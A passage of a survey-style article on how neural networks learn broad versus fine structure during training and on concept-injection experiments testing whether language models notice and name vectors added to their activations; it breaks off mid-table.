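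These results support the idea that models learn simple statistics first, but they also show that it is hard to tell when a model learns a concept. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For some concepts it peaked several times or rose again late in training. A concept can therefore have several plausible learning times, and the order in which two concepts seem to be learned may depend on the measure used.

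### A grammar with three levels of category

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, directly tested the order in which categories are learned, using an invented language. Every sentence has one word from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q, plus a filler word at the beginning or end. Each category has 40 words. N, P and Q each split into two halves, and the halves of P and Q split again into quarters of ten words. The words in a sentence must come from matching halves and quarters, so a word from the first quarter of P can only precede a word from the first quarter of Q.

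The researchers trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and four numbers per token, and saved it every 1,000 steps. They plotted how it represented the words of P and Q at each save. The words had separated into P and Q by step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000, and into quarters by step 134,000. They trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct category, half and quarter for the last word. The models learned the broad category first, and the order was the same in six versions of the language, including three in which the categories appeared in different orders.

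The probability measure favours this result, because any probability given to the correct quarter also counts towards the half and the whole category. The rankings of individual words are better evidence. In one model at step 15,000, the 40 most probable words were exactly the words of Q, but words from all four quarters were mixed together. The model had thus learned the broad category before the finer rule, and it ranked some sentences that never occurred in its training above some that did. This error resembles a network's temporary prediction that a salmon can fly.

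The design of the language may partly explain the order. All three preceding categories signal that a word from Q is coming. N and P both indicate which half it comes from, but only P indicates the quarter. The broad distinction therefore has more evidence behind it, and more evidence also makes a mode stronger in a deep linear network. The model's small size may also have forced it to learn the categories one level at a time, so the step counts are weak evidence about ordinary language models.

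### Verb classes before individual verbs

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied a more realistic case, using 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model trained on web text. They compared verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. "Give" and "sell" go with a recipient ("to the family"), while "go" and "walk" go with a place ("to the airport"). For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the", then measured how much these averages differed between each pair of verbs.

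The model distinguished these two classes about 50 steps before it distinguished verbs within either class. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. Individual verbs never diverged before the classes did. In a simple baseline that only counted which words occurred with each verb, individual verbs diverged first and classes formed later. Some of the early difference between classes might come from other words in the sentences, since the researchers used natural sentences that varied from verb to verb.

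They also measured when three kinds of grammatical knowledge appeared, and the order was the same in three training runs. Transitivity (whether a verb needs an object) appeared before step 100, verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses around step 1,000 or later. Relative clauses can require the model to connect words that are far apart. In "the person that they sold the land to", for example, the noun that belongs after "to" is at the start of the phrase.

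This sequence is weaker evidence that broad categories come first, because relative clauses are not a finer version of transitivity. It fits the idea that short-range patterns come before long-range ones, but Jian and Manning caution that how often each construction occurs could also explain it. The comparison of classes with individual verbs is more relevant to the order of categories. GPT-2 therefore provides some evidence for both orders.

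### Features that become more general

A crosscoder resembles the sparse autoencoder described earlier, but researchers train it on activations from several checkpoints at once, so they can see whether a feature persists, disappears or changes its role during training. Ge and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones emerging later.

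*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports an apparent shift from narrow to broad features. After 1 billion tokens of training, some features responded to a single piece of a word, such as "-ists" in "elitists". Later features responded to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. The shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

The apparent conflict with the verb study may arise because the two methods measure different things. A model can treat "give" and "sell" alike because it hasn't yet learned how they differ, even if it has no feature for the class. A crosscoder would find a general feature only once the model represented the group explicitly. The crosscoder's features also describe words the model has read, while the verb study measured its predictions for the next word.

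### Learning nested rules from the bottom up

Networks learn small-scale structure first when trained on artificial data generated by the random hierarchy model. The model starts with one hidden symbol, replaces it with a short string of lower-level symbols, and repeats this for each new symbol until it reaches the visible tokens. Every symbol has m possible replacements. Neighbouring tokens usually come from the same replacement, while tokens far apart are related only through hidden symbols several levels up. A rule at a higher level therefore affects a longer stretch of the sequence.

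Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, calculated how much data each level requires. A network can learn a rule once the statistical link that the rule creates stands out from random variation in the sample. If v is the number of symbols at each level, the size of the link at level ℓ is roughly

1/√(v³ m^(ℓ+2))

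and the random variation in P examples is roughly

1/√(v² m P)

The two are equal when

P = v m^(ℓ+1)

A network needs m times as many examples to learn the rules one level higher, where m is the number of replacements per symbol. With eight replacements, it needs eight times as many.

Diffusion models that they trained on such data behaved as predicted. With a moderate amount of data, the models generated sequences that obeyed the low-level rules but broke the high-level ones. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found the same stages in transformers that predict the next token. The transformers' error fell in steps, one for each level.

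Luo and colleagues then continued training on data that used only some of the replacement rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output, starting at the lowest level. But their activations represented the deleted and remaining rules as equivalent for far longer, so, as with OLMo 3, the models' output did not reliably show what they represented internally.

Text and images gave similar results. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion language model with about 165 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text. After 100 million tokens, it produced strings of mostly unrelated words. After a billion, it produced plausible short sequences of words but not coherent sentences. By the end, its text was coherent over longer stretches. Correlations between words in the generated text also showed that the range of coherence grew with training.

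The image results are less clear. An image diffusion model first produced textures, then broad areas of colour and vague structures, then object-like parts, and finally consistent scenes. Broad areas of colour came before well-defined details, so the model did not simply progress from small features to large ones. When the researchers compared generated and real pictures using a ResNet-18, the activations matched first in the early layers and later in the deeper ones. By that measure, local features came before more abstract ones.

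### When each order is expected

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, found that transformers don't always learn from the bottom up, even when the rules are nested. In their languages, a root symbol produces two hidden symbols, each of which produces two visible tokens. A transformer has to predict the fourth token from the other three. The third token shares a parent with the fourth, but the first two are related to the fourth only through the root.

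The order depended on how many replacements each symbol commonly had. In dense grammars, where each symbol had many, the transformer learned to use the neighbouring token first and the distant ones much later. With 48 symbols, training time increased roughly a thousandfold before the transformer began to use the distant tokens. In sparse grammars, where each symbol had a handful, it learned to use all three tokens together. The table shows how the time needed grew with V, the number of symbols.

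| Grammar | Time to use the neighbouring token | Time to use the distant tokens | Effect of doubling V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Proportional to V | Proportional to V³ | 2 times and 8 times as long |
| Sparse | Proportional to √V | Proportional to √V | About 1.4 times as long for both |

The distant tokens reduced the transformer's uncertainty more, relative to the neighbouring token, in the sparse grammar than in the dense one. This difference is likely because a hidden symbol with few replacements is easy to infer from the tokens it produced, although Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta leave open how the transformer learns the hidden symbols.

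Much of this evidence fits the rule that networks first learn the patterns that stand out most in their data. They tend to learn broad categories first when members of a category share many properties, or when many parts of the input reveal the category. They tend to learn short-range patterns first when distant parts of the input are related only through several uncertain steps. A language model might thus learn that a noun follows "the" well before it learns which noun is likely, and before it can connect a noun to a verb twenty words later.

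Spectral bias shows that the data are not the only factor, and the training method matters too. For a model that looks at only one previous token, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta calculated that learning time grows with V in dense grammars and √V in sparse ones under Adam, a training method that rescales each weight's updates. Under plain gradient descent, it would grow with V² in dense grammars and V in sparse ones. The theory of deep linear networks assumes plain gradient descent, so its learning times may not carry over to models trained with Adam.

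### When coarse labels leave out the details

A deep linear network learns weak modes late, but it does learn them, because it has to predict every property. A network that has to predict only a broad label may never learn the details. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a two-layer convolutional network and simplified pictures made of patches. The pictures belong to two broad classes, each with k subclasses. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the shape of a dog's ear. Others contain a feature found only in one subclass, and the rest are noise.

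With broad labels, each subclass feature appears about k times less often than the common feature, so the units that detect it grow about k times more slowly. Once the common features are enough for confident, correct answers, little error remains to drive further learning. The network's response to a subclass feature then stays below roughly log(d)/k, where d is the number of values in a patch, which is negligible when there are many subclasses. With fine labels, both kinds of feature are equally common within each subclass, so their units grow at similar speeds.

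The missing details matter for pictures without the common feature, such as a close-up of fur. Within the limits of the proof, a network trained on broad labels keeps making errors on these pictures however long it trains, while the error rate of a network trained on fine labels approaches zero. The proof assumes that the training set contains no such pictures, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect. Real training sets contain some difficult examples, and training on these can lead a network to learn the details.

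In their experiments, training on finer labels helped up to a point. A vision transformer classified ImageNet's 1,000 classes more accurately after first training on a larger collection with finer labels. They also trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of plants and animals, using labels of varying fineness, and tested it on 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of training classes grew to about a thousand, then rose again. Labels assigned at random gave the worst results, so finer classes have to reflect real differences between the pictures to help.

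The networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on as few as eight classes matched human judgements of similarity, but those judgements may depend mostly on broad categories, so the networks may still have failed to learn fine detail. Testing them on close-ups or on breeds of dog would show how much they missed.

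## Can a language model notice a change in its processing without knowing what changed?

Language models sometimes report correctly that something has altered their processing but misidentify the change. After researchers altered the activations of one large model, it reported a change in up to 54% of its coherent replies but named the change correctly in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". Part of this apparent awareness arises because altered models say "yes" to many kinds of odd questions. The rest seems closer to a signal that something changed than to a rough summary of what changed.

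Probes and lenses show researchers what information a network contains, whether or not the network can report it. A model's own account is harder to interpret because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can describe an inner state fluently without access to one. Researchers can check such a description only if they know the true state, and the simplest way to know it is to create that state themselves.

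### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of the company's Claude models by adding vectors to their activations. Researchers had long used this technique, called steering, to push a model towards a topic, but Lindsey used it to create a change that the model might notice.

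The first step is to make a vector for a concept, such as bread. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at one layer, at the last token before the reply. The researcher then does the same for 100 unrelated words and subtracts their average:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. The second step adds this vector to the residual stream at the same layer while the model works on a different text:

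h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection, which Lindsey set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The injection starts just before the model reads the question and continues through every token of its reply. The words in the prompt stay the same.

In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another model grades the reply. To succeed, a reply must be coherent, claim a detection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept or something close to it.

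The last condition matters because steering makes a model drift towards talking about bread, and the model could then infer what had happened from its own words. In one trial with a late injection layer, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted such cases as failures.

Control trials with no injection measure how often the model falsely reports one. Other control trials pair an injection with an unrelated question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, to test whether the vector simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

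### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In successful trials the model reported the injection immediately, before the concept appeared in its reply, so it must have relied on something in its activations. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to the unrelated questions.

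The model might have claimed a detection only to have a reason to talk about bread, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

The model failed much more often than it succeeded. It often did not report weak injections, and strong ones overwhelmed it. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust as though it could see one.

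The 20% figure counts only replies in which the model both noticed a change and named it correctly, so it doesn't show how often the model noticed a change but misnamed it. Lindsey considered noticing the more interesting half. The vector already pushes the model to talk about bread, which largely explains how it can name the change once it has noticed one. To notice a change, the model has to compare its activations with what it would expect from the context. Lindsey suggested that it might have a mechanism for detecting anomalies.

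### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested noticing a change separately from identifying it. They used Lindsey's prompt on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other common nouns. Varying the layer and strength gave 61,575 trials for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama. The table gives the rates among coherent replies, averaged over strengths.

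| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest rate of correct names | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest rate of correct names | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Even with no false alarms in 30 control trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. The lowest detection rates may therefore reflect only false alarms, but the highest are far above 10%.

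In Qwen, which has 94 layers, detection worked best with injections about a third of the way through the model, and naming worked best at about three quarters. Lindsey's best layer, at two thirds, may therefore reflect naming more than detection. In Llama, however, detection and naming peaked at the same layer, so this pattern does not hold for every model.

Lederman and Mahowald propose that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects an anomaly but not which concept caused it. Correct names would then come from ordinary steering, and wrong names would be whatever word the model tends to produce by default. The wrong names fit this well. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names (74.8%) and was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong names were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

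Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. When asked to "Name a word", with no injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gives it 0.01%, so the same explanation does not work for Llama, and Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open. Lindsey found a similar habit in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When it raised false alarms, it most often claimed to notice "apple" or "elephant".

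Lederman and Mahowald note that wrong names were unrelated to the injected concept, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because their grading made it almost certain. The grader had instructions to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood", such as "hamburger" for "food", so a near miss counted as correct. Correct names were still rare under this generous grading, which is better evidence.

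### Three attempts to pull noticing and naming apart

If one process produced both the detection and the name, anything that improved one should improve the other. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by editing the transcript so that, after the researcher explains the setup, the model appears to reply with the injected word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". Qwen's rate of correct names rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4, from 22.7% to 34.1%. In Llama, the largest gains were 9.3 points for naming and 7.8 for detection. Neither model reported an injection when the reply contained such a word but nothing had been injected.

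The gap is modest in absolute terms, especially in Llama, but larger in proportion. At layer 40, Llama's rate of correct naming more than doubled, from 8.1% to 17.4%, while its detection rate rose by only about a quarter. The models apparently used the visible word more to decide what to name than to decide whether anything had happened.

Another experiment stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Many of its correct identifications must therefore have come from the vector steering the reply word by word, which supports the content-agnostic account.

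At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Qwen's detection was strongest within this range, so the experiment does not separate noticing the injection from naming the concept where that would matter most.

The last experiment measured when the names appeared in Qwen's replies, for injections at layers 20 to 35. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. Qwen often answered the detection question with its first token, which is unsurprising because the prompt asks about detection first. The delay between wrong and correct names is more informative. It suggests that Qwen gave a default name unless the vector had time to push it towards the right one.

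Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern to people noticing something real about their own processing and then making up an explanation for it. The comparison draws on a well-known account of human self-knowledge by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

### Does injection simply make models say yes?

A vector that pushes a model towards "yes" would make it report a change even if it hadn't noticed one. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence, asked whether it had detected one, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO". When they counted any rise in the "YES" score relative to "NO" as a detection, the apparent accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer.

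They then injected the same vectors and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The score for "YES" relative to "NO" rose by 3.22 on these questions, compared with 3.19 on the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. A general shift toward "YES" therefore explained the whole effect without introspection. The 97.3% was also less impressive than it sounds, because the model's score for "YES" was usually 3.96 below its score for "NO". After a rise of 3.19, it would still have answered "NO" on average.

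The larger models don't show such a uniform shift. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen and Llama 20 unrelated questions during injection, with 750 trials per question. Nearly all the questions that each model answered "no" without injection stayed below 3% "yes" with it. One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, where "yes" answers rose to 22.7%, which may be connected with the apples.

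Questions that imitate the injection prompt gave less reassuring results. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it could feel hands. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, it never said yes to the cow question.

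The detection rate for real injections was between 30% and 60%, higher than the rate for any of these questions at the layers where the effect was clearest. But if the question about hands measures how readily an altered model agrees to strange claims, this readiness could account for around half of the reported detections. Lederman and Mahowald see the remaining gap as evidence of real detection. This seems reasonable, although the gap may also arise partly because a plausible claim is easier to agree to than an absurd one.

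They also asked Qwen to read a transcript and judge whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. Qwen had no evidence either way. When they injected a thought into Qwen itself, at many layers it said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At early layers it said yes much more often about itself, and in an earlier version of their paper they took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states.

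Lederman and Mahowald later lost confidence in that reading. The prompt about another model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen itself, Qwen's detection rate fell to about the same low level. A short prompt about another model raised the rate of false reports, though often not to the level of Qwen's reports about itself. Prompt length therefore explains much of the gap they had first attributed to direct access.

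*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a different reply to the objection. If detection came from one direction in activation space that promotes "yes", a vector and its opposite could not both cause it, because one would push towards "yes" and the other away. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the difference and its opposite separately into Gemma3-27B. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs it usually missed.

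This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but any strong enough disturbance might still make the model more likely to agree, and both versions of the vector disturb it. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because without an injection there is no disturbance to make the model more likely to agree.

False alarms do matter for comparing models. In the same study, Gemma3-27B gave none with the standard prompt, even when the prompt misleadingly described injections as rare. But its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought 42.3% of the time without injection and about as often with it. A detection rate of 40% is therefore evidence of detection only if the model makes the claim less often without injection.

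### Locating a disturbance

Hahami and colleagues also found abilities in Llama 3.1 8B that a shift towards answering "yes" can't explain. They showed the model ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them and asked for that sentence's number. With injections at layer 2 of 32, the model chose the right sentence 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected vectors of different strengths at two sentences, it identified the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance.

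Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later than about the first third of the network. The model had to find the disturbance but didn't need to know which concept was involved. The result is also limited because it depends on injecting in early layers. Adding a vector at layer 2 is similar to replacing the words of a sentence with strange ones, and any model that can read might notice a strange sentence. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo 3 can also learn during training to report the location of a disturbance.

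### Altered activations or an unusual prompt?

In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual exactly when someone has altered them, so a model that only detected something odd would give the same answers as one that recognised the alteration. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials in which a prompt, rather than a vector added to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. The prompt opened with about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with X".

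When they allowed only two answers, an injected thought or nothing, several models reported an injection after these prompts as well.

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt urging a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

The table uses figures from Singh and colleagues to show the share of trials in which each model reported an injected thought. Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after the obsessive prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern most clearly, also labelled many of these prompts as injections.

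This part of the test is a little unfair because a prompt that tells a model to be obsessed with sushi does put a thought into it, in the everyday sense, and the model had no better answer to choose. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option for manipulation of the prompt. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B then labelled real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time. It labelled the obsessive prompts as prompt manipulation only 27.7% of the time, although the evidence was in the prompt itself.

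Singh and colleagues conclude that a model may pass Lindsey's test because of a general sensitivity to irregularity. They would not count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own state *as* its state. A simple rule that output "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector was unusually long could pass the test without representing the model's state in this way.

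Their critique is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that the model doesn't know which concept changed its processing. It makes the signal even less specific, because the model also wouldn't know what kind of event caused the change. But a model might fail to tell the two kinds of event apart for other reasons. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Introspection* that a manipulated prompt also changes the activations, so a model might have access to its altered state and still be confused about the source. The models may also have found the obsessive prompts odd by reading them, through a different route from the one that responds to a vector.

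### Evidence that some content gets through

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give the strongest evidence against the idea that a model detects a change without any information about what changed. As a transformer reads a text, it stores information about each token that later tokens can use through attention. The researchers injected a vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so the model had to rely on the stored information.

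With the plain prompt, injection barely changed the probability of "yes", from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The researchers then gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. They used the logit lens at layer 62 of 64 to read which number the model favoured, then calculated the mutual information between that number and the injected concept. Identifying the concept exactly would take log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits, the explanatory document gave 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. Gaining 1.05 bits is like narrowing nine equally likely options down to between four and five.

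| Injected concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These figures come from the prompt with the explanatory document. The model was right about 30% of the time on average, against 11% by chance, but two concepts account for most of that accuracy. "Programming" and "truth" made up three quarters of all its choices, much as "apple" dominated Qwen3-235B's free guesses. A default answer alone would give no mutual information, because it would be the same whatever the researchers had injected. "Love" is a clearer case than "programming", since the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as on average.

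Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist, but argue that this doesn't show the model recognizes what was injected. If something about love remains in the stored activations, the model may choose "love" from a list because the word matches what is already active, without registering that anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had anticipated a simpler version of this objection by asking for the word's number in a shuffled list, since an urge to write "love" would not produce the right digit. They concede that their design doesn't exclude a representation that persists and later influences the choice, and that such persistence, together with a signal that something changed but not what, could produce all of their results.

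Their own data are mixed on whether noticing and identifying go together. Across the 24 prompts for the 32B model, those that made it better at detecting an injection also tended to make it better at picking the concept, with a correlation of 0.68. In two larger models the correlation was about 0.2 and not statistically significant. The 32B model also picked the concept best with a prompt that left its detection at chance, which is hard to explain if the model has to notice an injection before it can identify the concept.

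Lindsey also inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. It accepted the word as its own more often when Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the conversation before the word appeared. Injecting the vector for a random other word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the word had appeared did not make Claude more likely to accept it. Claude's answer therefore depended on whether its earlier state matched the word.

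In this test and the test with nine concepts, the prompt supplied the candidate word and the model only had to match it. Lindsey's main test and Lederman and Mahowald's required the model to produce the name. Lederman and Mahowald's models also named concepts better when the word was already in the transcript. A model may therefore be able to match an injected concept to a word it is given even when it can't name the concept unaided, just as people recognise names they can't recall. This would reconcile most of the results, though no one has tested it directly by asking the same model both kinds of question about the same injections.

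### An alarm without a summary

Of the meanings of "global" set out at the start, these results best fit an unspecific signal. They give little support to the idea that a model first works out a coarse description, such as "something to do with food", and fills in "bread" later. If it did, it would tend to name other foods when it failed to name bread. The generous grading would have counted those answers as correct, but correct answers were still rare.

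Vectors that stand for no concept can also trigger the signal. Lindsey injected random vectors into Claude Opus 4.1, and the model detected them in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors also worked about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength, and the words the model claimed to notice followed no visible pattern.

Unlike the simple alarm described earlier, the model responds to a vector's direction as well as its length, even if its report reveals little about that direction. Lindsey's random vectors had to be about four times as long as the concept vectors in the main experiment before the model noticed any. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. Detection also varied among concepts, and Claude was best at detecting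 abstract ones such as "justice" and "betrayal".

These experiments measure what a model reports first, so they also do not show that it notices a change in earlier layers than it identifies the concept. Qwen3-235B reported a change before it named the concept, but it could have computed the name first and failed to use it. The tested models were released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may name injected concepts more reliably.

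## Where inside the network do the noticing and the naming happen?

Some parts of a network largely determine whether the model reports an altered activation but have much less influence on what the report says. Two studies found such parts in the middle or later layers of four open models. In three of these models, the answer to where the alteration is settles in slightly later layers. It is less clear that a model detects an injection before it identifies the injected concept, because the injected vector carries the concept from the start.

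### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers added concept vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, and the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials. They then changed one component at a time in the later layers to find out what the report depended on.

For each layer, the researchers replaced the MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Doing this at layer 45, at depth 0.73, reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. When they instead copied MLP outputs from runs with an injection into runs without one, only the output at layer 45 significantly raised the rate of reports. Layer 45 also mattered most when they injected at layer 29, so its role doesn't depend on a particular distance from the injection. The researchers call MLPs at about 70% depth necessary and sufficient for detection, but "necessary" is too strong,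 since 62% of the detections remained without layer 45's contribution.

To see what the MLPs compute, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that splits its output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature by how far it pushes the model towards "Yes" rather than "No":

score = a × w·(u(Yes) − u(No))

a is the feature's activity, w is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and u(Yes) and u(No) are the rows for the two words in the output matrix W_U. The researchers call the 200 features with the most negative scores, which push hardest towards "No", gate features. The top one, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to words just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". Gate features are often most active when there is no injection. They become less active as the injected vector gets longer, whether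 it points in a given direction or its opposite.

The researchers then kept the injection but reset the gate features to the values they have without it, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gate features' values from an injected run into a normal run made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. The model therefore seems to report a change mainly because the gate features stop pushing it towards "No".

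This result doesn't fully answer the worry that injection makes models agree with odd claims. The gate features respond to "no" in many contexts, so weakening them might also make the model agree with other claims it would normally deny. Running the same tests on a question like the one about thoughts in a cow's mind would show whether the gates are specific to questions about injection.

### How many small signals switch off the gates

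A gate that becomes quieter for opposite vectors needs help from earlier layers, because a single feature typically responds to only one direction. Suppose x is how far the injection moves the activation along some line, and two earlier features respond to movement in opposite directions, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If both suppress the gate, its activity is

g = max(0, b − c·max(0, x) − c·max(0, −x)) = max(0, b − c|x|)

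where b is its level without an injection and c is the strength of the suppression. The gate then falls whichever way x moves. With enough earlier features covering enough directions, almost any large disturbance would switch it off.

The researchers call features of this type evidence carriers. Most lie just after the injection, peaking at layer 38, while the gate features lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", and others to generic material such as interjections. For six example concepts, resetting the carriers to their values without an injection roughly doubled the activity of the top gate feature, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950.

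The carriers' effect on the model's answers is much more spread out. The researchers had to reset 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and copying all of them into a normal run raised detection only to about 10.5%. Changing so many features at once gives little evidence about any one of them, so the evidence is stronger for the gates than for particular carriers.

### A partly separate route to the name

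To test naming without detection, the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue, which they call forced identification. The table shows how forced identification changed when they reset each group of features to the values it has without an injection.

| Features reset | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
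| 200 gate features | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names, so the model can often still name a concept when it no longer reports noticing anything. Resetting the carriers affected naming more, which is partly expected because the researchers selected carriers whose activity correlated with correct naming.

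They also conclude that identification relies on later layers than detection. When they varied the injection layer, detection peaked for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification improved with later injections. But this experiment varies where the vector enters the network, which may differ from where the model uses it. A vector for "bread" added near the output pushes almost directly towards the word "bread", and it leaves few layers in which carriers could switch off the gates. The result therefore shows that detection needs more processing after the injection than naming does, but not that, for an injection at layer 37, the model works out the name after it has decided to report a change.

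When the injected concept was "bread", food-related features were active at the injection layer, and they fed into the evidence carriers along with generic features. In this sense, the specific content comes first, and the network turns it into a general signal.

In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa found a similar conversion in a model they trained to detect steering. Vectors for different concepts gradually rotated towards one shared direction as they passed through the layers. They fitted a formula to predict the rotated vector and added the predicted vector at layer 41, skipping layers 28 to 40. The model detected this with a probability of 0.503, about the same as for an ordinary injection. Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, barely more than the 0.309 for random noise of the same length. Late layers therefore seem to need earlier layers to convert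 the signal.

### Preference training and the gates

The gate pattern is strong in the released Gemma3-27B but much weaker in its base version, whose replies claim to detect thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. To find out which stage of training makes the difference, the same researchers tested public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. After pretraining, its developers trained it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

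The useful measure is the detection rate with an injection minus the rate without one. This difference was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO. The researchers then trained the supervised checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, varying how they used the pairs.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarms |
|---|---|
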